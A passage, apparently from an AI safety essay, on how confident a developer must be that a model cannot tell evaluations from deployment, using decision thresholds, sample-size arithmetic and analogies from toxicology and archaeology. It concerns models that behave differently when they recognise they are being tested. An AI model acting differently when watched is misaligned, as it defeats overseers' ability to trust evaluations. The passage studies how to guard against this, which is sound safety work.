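Dardashti and colleagues found a similar limit for black holes. Each new kind of fluid adds support, but the total levels off, and even a very large variety would not settle the matter. To get below 23%, the developer needs a method without the same blind spots, such as a classifier she trains on the model itself. Similarly, according to the later revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, archaeologists interpreting ancient rock art can reach strong conclusions by combining moderately strong analogies with other evidence.

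### How sure a developer has to be

Whether 31% or 10% is low enough depends on what the two possible mistakes would cost. The developer might trust an evaluation that the model can recognise, or she might reject one that it can't. If the first mistake costs *R* times as much as the second, she should trust the evaluation only when

> chance that the model can recognise it < 1 / (1 + *R*)

A 31% chance that an evaluation is bad is low enough to trust it only if trusting a bad evaluation would do no more than 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. At a 10% chance, trusting a bad one could do up to 9 times as much harm. If it would do 99 times as much, the chance must be below 1%.

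Toxicologists face the same trade-off. LaFollette and Shanks cite an estimate that tests on rodents would misclassify 30% of chemicals, even on the doubtful assumption that rats predict cancer in people as well as in mice. The tests would wrongly classify 3% of chemicals as safe and 27% as harmful. A regulator who mainly fears missing a carcinogen might accept those errors, but LaFollette and Shanks consider the social cost enormous.

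A 1% standard is extremely demanding for the human team. If we start from a 50% chance that the model can do the task, and people fail 90% of the time when it can't, they could miss no more than 0.9% of what the model can recognise. To show this with 95% confidence, the team would have to succeed on every one of about 330 pairs of environments that a released model could tell apart. Few developers could afford that many expert sessions. A human exercise can more realistically support a decision that a developer can reverse, such as a small trial in which people review each of the model's actions before it takes effect, because a mistake there would do much less harm.
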